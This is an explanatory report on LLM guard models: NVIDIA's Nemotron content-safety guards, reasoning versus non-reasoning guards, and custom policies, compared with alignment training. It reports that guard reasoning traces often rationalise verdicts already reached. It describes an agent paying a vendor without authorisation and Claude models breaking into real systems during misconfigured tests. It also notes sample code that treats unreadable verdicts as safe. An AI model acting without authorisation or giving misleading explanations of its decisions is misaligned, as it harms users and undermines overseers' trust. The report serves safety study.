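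Later work gives mixed support for this advice. *DynaGuard* (2025), which introduces a guard model unrelated to the DynaGuardrail test, reports only a 1.3% difference in F1 between the model's two modes. But *LPG* (2026) reports that guards of this kind are brittle without reasoning, with accuracy changing by up to 7.4 points when the same rules appear in a different order.

A single switch is also crude for a policy with both easy and hard rules. *AdaGuard* (2026) describes a guard that predicts how difficult each rule will be to apply to a given message. In its adaptive mode, the guard writes reasoning only for the difficult rules and gives a direct verdict on the rest.

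### The released 4B model

In November 2025, NVIDIA released Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B, a dual-mode guard based on this research and fine-tuned from Google's Gemma 3 4B. According to the model card, *Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B Overview*, the training data combines the Aegis examples with the topic dialogues and uses one-sentence reasoning traces to save time. Sreedhar co-wrote an article on the same approach, *Custom Policy Enforcement with Reasoning*, in December 2025, according to Rebedea's profile on Hugging Face, which hosts the model.

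The card includes an example of a custom policy. A support assistant for TechSupport Inc. may help with computers, printers and software, but may not give financial, medical, legal, political or relationship advice. The assistant suggests some steps to a customer whose printer will not connect to Wi-Fi, and the customer then asks which stocks to buy. According to the guard's trace, this is a request for investment recommendations, which the policy explicitly rules out. The guard labels the message "harmful", which here means only that it breaks the policy.

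Developers can set a custom policy in NeMo Guardrails by editing a text file. NVIDIA's *Deploy Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B* shows two ways. A bank could keep the standard list of categories and add one for financial advice, with a sentence of explanation. An electronics shop could replace the list with its own allowed and disallowed topics. Reasoning is a separate setting, which the sample configuration leaves off.

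The guide also contains risky sample code for developers who change the wording of the verdict. The code treats a message as safe if the program cannot read the verdict. Anyone who copied it would reproduce the kind of fault that NVIDIA later fixed in its IORails engine.

By the card's figures, reasoning makes little difference to this model's accuracy. It lowers the average F1 on standard tests from 0.848 to 0.842 and raises it on custom policies from 0.857 to 0.868. Sreedhar and colleagues had found something similar when they repeated their main comparison on Gemma 3 4B. Reasoning raised the standard score from 0.807 to 0.830 but the custom-policy score only from 0.831 to 0.834. It lowered F1 on the rule against tax advice from 0.874 to 0.745.

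The evidence for the large gain on custom policies therefore comes from one 8B model. The paper acknowledges that its conclusions may not hold for other models and sizes, that all the traces came from one teacher, and that all the data was in English.

### A guard that does not reason

A more direct challenge came in June 2026 from *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026). Na trained Llama 3.2 1B on GuardReasoner's 127,465 examples, comparing versions trained with reasoning traces to versions trained with verdicts only. Averaged over three training runs each, the F1 scores were 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without, out of 100. Na says earlier work lacked this kind of comparison on the same base model, although Sreedhar and colleagues had made one in 2025 with a larger model.

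Na also trained LeanGuard, an encoder model that labels text without generating any. LeanGuard has 395 million parameters, about a third as many as the smaller GuardReasoner model, and needs roughly a hundredth of the computation. It scored 82.90 against GuardReasoner's 82.05. With a quarter of the training data it scored 81.43, so guards that don't reason can also work with little data.

The two guards differed more at a strict threshold. When Na allowed each guard to flag only 1% of harmless messages, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of the harmful ones and the reasoning guard caught 10.1%. The reasoning guard's confidence was nearly always close to 0 or 1, so its scores gave little basis for ranking doubtful cases. For an application where almost every message is harmless, the catch rate at this threshold may matter more than average F1.

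Na tested only standard moderation, where Sreedhar and colleagues had also found almost no benefit from reasoning. None of the tests supplied a custom policy, and LeanGuard has no input for one. It classifies only whether the request is harmful, whether the response is harmful and whether the response is a refusal, so the bank would have to retrain it to enforce a ban on investment advice. Na expects that reasoning could still help with policies that involve several steps, combine rules or require looking something up.

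In Na's other experiments, the reasoning guard's verdict changed on only about 5% of inputs when it regenerated its reasoning. Its internal state pointed to the eventual verdict almost from the start of the reasoning trace. The trace seems largely to justify a verdict the model has already reached, so a plausible trace is weak evidence of why a guard blocked a message. NVIDIA, in its card, still recommends traces for debugging and auditing, and Na agrees that a readable explanation can be useful to an auditor.

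### Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety

NVIDIA has since deprecated its hosted version of the 4B reasoning model, according to the *nemotron-content-safety-reasoning-4b* page. The company's June 2026 guard, Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety, is also built on Gemma 3 4B and still supports custom policies and optional reasoning. The card for version 1.2, NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026), lists twelve languages.

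The card's example uses a custom policy to relax a rule. A user asks which supplements might lower their cholesterol. NVIDIA says the default policy would block this request, presumably as unauthorised advice. The custom policy allows general questions about health and diet, so the guard allows the request. The printed trace covers this decision in a few sentences, followed by a longer passage on how to format the answer.

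NVIDIA reports the following scores on the two custom-policy tests:

| Policy | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| General safety | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| No financial advice | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| No tax advice | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Prompt injection | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Game developer | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Public prosecutor | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Book publisher | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Arabic-language learning | 1.00 | 1.00 |
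| Film producer | 0.86 | 0.73 |

The nine scores average about 0.85 with or without reasoning. Reasoning raises the score on the game developer's policy about as much as it lowers the score on the film producer's, even though both policies relax the usual limits. A deployer therefore cannot tell from the type of policy which mode will work better, and would have to try both on its own examples. Independent results would help, but Artificial Analysis has tested NVIDIA's guards only on standard datasets and lists policies supplied at runtime as a subject for future benchmarks.

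## How does this approach compare with alignment inside the model?

A guard model checks only the text that passes to or from another model. The other model usually has embedded rails from its own alignment training, so a deployer has to decide how much to rely on those rails and how much on the guard model.

Ghosh and colleagues present guard models and alignment training as different strategies. Their examples of alignment training are reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns from people's ratings of its answers, and Constitutional AI, in which a model critiques and revises its answers against written principles and then learns from the results. They object that both methods take a lot of resources, require a definition of harmful content in advance, and leave the model vulnerable. Their own guard also needs a definition, since its training data relies on a taxonomy,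 although a developer can add categories in the prompt. The objection about resources is also weaker than it looks, because a language model can supply the feedback in place of human raters, as Rebedea and colleagues noted in 2023.

### What an outer layer adds

The papers' case for an outer layer is that its rules are readable, easy to change, specific to one application and independent of any one model. Some of these advantages are only partial. For example, the rules carry over between models, but the 2023 toolkit needs differently worded prompts for different models.

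Reading the rules is also easier than checking how a language model applies them. The Aegis guard at least gives the category of harm behind its verdict. Ghosh and colleagues report an accuracy of up to 94% for these categories, which is generous because they count a category as correct if it belongs to the same broad theme as the true one.

Rebedea and colleagues advise developers to combine programmable rails with alignment training whenever possible, and not to rely on the toolkit alone, especially for safety. However, they consider the toolkit workable on its own for building assistants with a narrow task, since training a custom model for every possible task would be difficult.

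The distinction makes sense because the 2023 moderation rails use a "powerful, well-aligned LLM" to vet each message, so they depend on alignment training themselves.

In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar and colleagues similarly write that alignment gives a model basic, generic safety, that most production applications need a further layer of guardrails, and that guard models complement alignment.

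Sreedhar has also worked on alignment training. He co-authored *HelpSteer* (2023), a dataset of model answers that people rated on attributes of helpfulness, such as correctness and verbosity. Developers can use the ratings with SteerLM, an NVIDIA method that trains a model to produce answers with chosen levels of those attributes.

### Rules, costs and errors

| | Rails and guard models | Alignment training |
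|---|---|---|
| Who sets the rules | Mainly the application's deployer | Mainly the model's developer |
| What a change costs | Editing a file or prompt, then testing it | New training data, a training run and new tests |
| What it checks | Messages, replies and tool calls | Nothing separately; it changes how the model tends to respond |
| What happens when it errs | It blocks something harmless or passes something harmful, though the model may still refuse | The model refuses needlessly or does something harmful, though an outer check may still catch the harm |
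| What it shows about the model's aims | Almost nothing | Little, since good behaviour in training may not carry over |

Rails add some computation to every message they check, but they are easy to change. Alignment training is expensive up front and adds no separate check to each message.

Two layers protect better than one only if they fail on different requests. Suppose a model complies with 10% of harmful requests and its guard misses 10% of them. Then 1% get past both if the failures are unrelated, and 10% if both fail on the same requests. Some overlap seems likely, because guard models often start from the same base models as assistants. Using both layers can also increase false alarms, since either can turn away a harmless request.

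Neither guards nor alignment training reveal much about what a model tends to pursue when its instructions leave it a choice. A guard checks only the text of a reply. Developers use alignment training to change the model's tendencies, but good answers in training are limited evidence that they have succeeded. As Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati point out in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026), the training data covers only a sparse sample of possible interactions, so the assurance it provides is statistical.

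### Where the methods overlap

Guard models are fine-tuned language models. A deployer can give some of them a new policy without retraining, but usually has to retrain a guard to correct its general judgement. The outer layer therefore moves some of the training from the assistant to a smaller model, which is cheaper to train.

Topic-following, as in *CantTalkAboutThis*, also belongs partly to each approach. The deployer writes the rules, but the assistant learns to follow them, and no separate program checks its responses. Even rules for a single application can become embedded rails. Rebedea and colleagues mention doing this with prompt tuning, which trains a short prefix for the model's input and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

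To test whether topic data could be part of ordinary alignment training, Sreedhar and colleagues added their dialogues to the alignment data for a 15-billion-parameter model. The model's score on MT-Bench, a general test of chat quality marked out of ten, rose from 7.26 to 7.42, mainly because it followed instructions better in the second turn of a conversation.

The effect was larger on RuLES, a test of rule-following in 14 scenarios about games and computer security. Topic training raised the 43B model's score from 0.50 to 0.69. With this improvement, the model should need outside correction less often, but at 0.69 it still makes many mistakes for an outer check to catch.

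### Bad policies

A guard that applies whatever policy it is given can end up enforcing a bad one. In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar and colleagues consider it essential that a guard follow a custom policy even when the policy contradicts what the guard learned in training. A letting agency could therefore ban its assistant from discussing tenants' rights, and the guard might then label a tenant's question about them "harmful".

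In the ethics statement of *CantTalkAboutThis*, Sreedhar and colleagues acknowledge that developers could use topic-following to impose biases or predefined responses, and that topical instructions could serve unethical ends. They limited their dataset to mundane tasks, which reduces the risk of bias in the examples but does not restrict the rules that someone can later give a model trained on that dataset.

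Embedded rails provide some protection when a policy allows too much. A well-aligned assistant may still refuse to give instructions for making a weapon, even if the policy permits them. Embedded rails help much less when a policy forbids too much, because an input rail can block the tenant's question before the assistant receives it.

Much of the responsibility therefore falls on the deployer. Rebedea and colleagues urge developers to test their rails thoroughly before deploying an application. They describe their sample applications as demonstrations to customise and strengthen, not as ready-made safety features.

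### Harm that builds up over many steps

A deployer with a sensible policy can still miss harm that develops gradually. Ramnauth and colleagues describe a support assistant told to recommend professional help when a user shows signs of self-harm. If the signs accumulate over several turns, the assistant may not follow the instruction consistently. They name NeMo Guardrails among the frameworks that typically check individual inputs and outputs, although the danger may develop over the whole interaction. They add that many of the checks are learned models that make mistakes.

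Their alternative comes from robotics, where engineers model a system as a series of states:

s(t+1) = f(s(t), a(t), ξ(t))

Here s(t) is the state at step t, including the conversation so far and the condition of any tools. The model's action, a(t), could be a reply or a tool call, and ξ(t) stands for unpredictable influences such as the user's behaviour. The function f gives the next state. Safety means keeping the whole series of states within acceptable limits. A check on a(t) alone can pass an action that looks harmless but leads to a state where harm is hard to avoid.

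This criticism applies to what most rails check, not to their placement outside the model. Ramnauth and colleagues' system, the Grounded Observer, also sits outside the model. A second model compares the first model's proposed actions with a set of rules throughout an interaction, and can block, regenerate or redirect them. The team has applied it to small talk, autism therapy at home and behavioural de-escalation in schools, but does not claim absolute guarantees. The dialogue flows in NeMo Guardrails also follow a conversation over several turns.

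The problem is more serious with agents, which are models that carry out tasks by operating other software. Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety From Within*, give the example of an agent asked to review an invoice. It pays the right vendor the right amount, but without the user's authorisation. No single message in the exchange looks harmful.

Jiao and Anderson tested guard models, though not NVIDIA's, on pairs of agent records with the same messages and the same final action. Only the description of the tool that the agent called differed, and that difference made one record unsafe. The guards gave the unsafe record the higher risk score no more often than chance. When the unsafe record instead contained openly harmful content, they scored it higher more than 70% of the time.

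### A middle course

The guards' internal states contained information that their verdicts did not reflect. At each layer of a model, Jiao and Anderson averaged the difference between its internal activity on safe and unsafe records, then used that average to rank other pairs. At the best layer, this method ranked up to 94% of the tool-use pairs correctly.

They then built TACIT, a guard that feeds a model's internal states into a small classifier and generates no text. On six agent benchmarks, it averaged 86.2 out of 100 on macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for safe and unsafe cases, while the best existing guard they tested scored 62.3. When they left each benchmark out of TACIT's training before testing on it, the lead shrank to 4.6 points (65.7 against 61.1), so a deployer with a new kind of agent will probably see a gain closer to that.

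SIREN, an earlier guard from some of the same researchers, uses a model's internal features to detect ordinary harmful content. In *LLM Safety From Within*, Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) selected the features that best predicted harmful text and trained a small classifier on them, without changing the model. SIREN falls between the two approaches because it uses what the model has already learned but remains a separate part that a developer can replace.

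SIREN averaged 86.7 on seven content-safety datasets, compared with 83.4 for a guard fine-tuned from the same base model. SIREN had trained on other examples from all seven, which probably helped, but it also did better than the guard on a dataset it had not trained on.

SIREN lacks much of the flexibility of a programmable rail. It currently returns only "harmful" or "safe", so, like LeanGuard, it would need more training to enforce a custom rule. Jiao and colleagues leave detailed taxonomies to future work. SIREN uses a model's internal states to classify text, but the result does not establish what the model is trying to achieve.

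### Failures outside the list of harms

A list of harmful content does not cover every way a model can fail. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of cybersecurity tests in which Claude models broke into real systems. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

The tests did not involve NVIDIA's guards, and the models ran without the cyber safeguards in Anthropic's released versions, so any conclusions about content guards are inferences. In a security test, the same command can be acceptable against a simulated target and harmful against a real one, and the difference may not be visible in the command's text. Anthropic also uses alignment training, so the failures show gaps in that method as well.

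Sreedhar's papers are about the safety of applications and do not claim to detect misaligned aims, so these cases do not contradict their results. But the cases do show why a deployer would need other measures for a capable agent.

*Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025), NVIDIA's own risk document, includes guardrails alongside limits on use and autonomy, human oversight, access controls, incident response and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. Christopher Parisien, a co-author of Sreedhar's guardrail papers, is one of its four authors. According to the document, which applies from August 2025, NVIDIA was not developing frontier models, meaning models that exceed the most advanced ones in existence.

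The document scores each hazard with a formula:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Higher numbers are worse, so a hazard that is hard to detect scores higher on detectability. The maximum risk score is 64. In a sample analysis of disinformation, three measures reduce the risk from 49 to 5: blocking toxic prompts, limiting the rate of requests and watermarking the output. Blocking prompts alone could reduce the score to about 12 at best, because it affects only frequency, which runs from 1 to 4. The numbers are illustrative, but under this formula a guardrail that only makes a hazard rarer is not enough by itself.

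The document lists cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and large-scale discrimination as frontier hazards, but not loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop a system. Some of the proposed measures would still reduce that risk, such as preventing a model from setting its own sub-goals or carrying out long tasks.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published commitments of twelve companies, which may differ from what the companies do. NVIDIA scored 14%, against a median of 21%, on risk treatment, which covers the measures for reducing risk. The whole industry was weak on loss of control, with a median score of 6% for processes that would provide evidence of safety against it.
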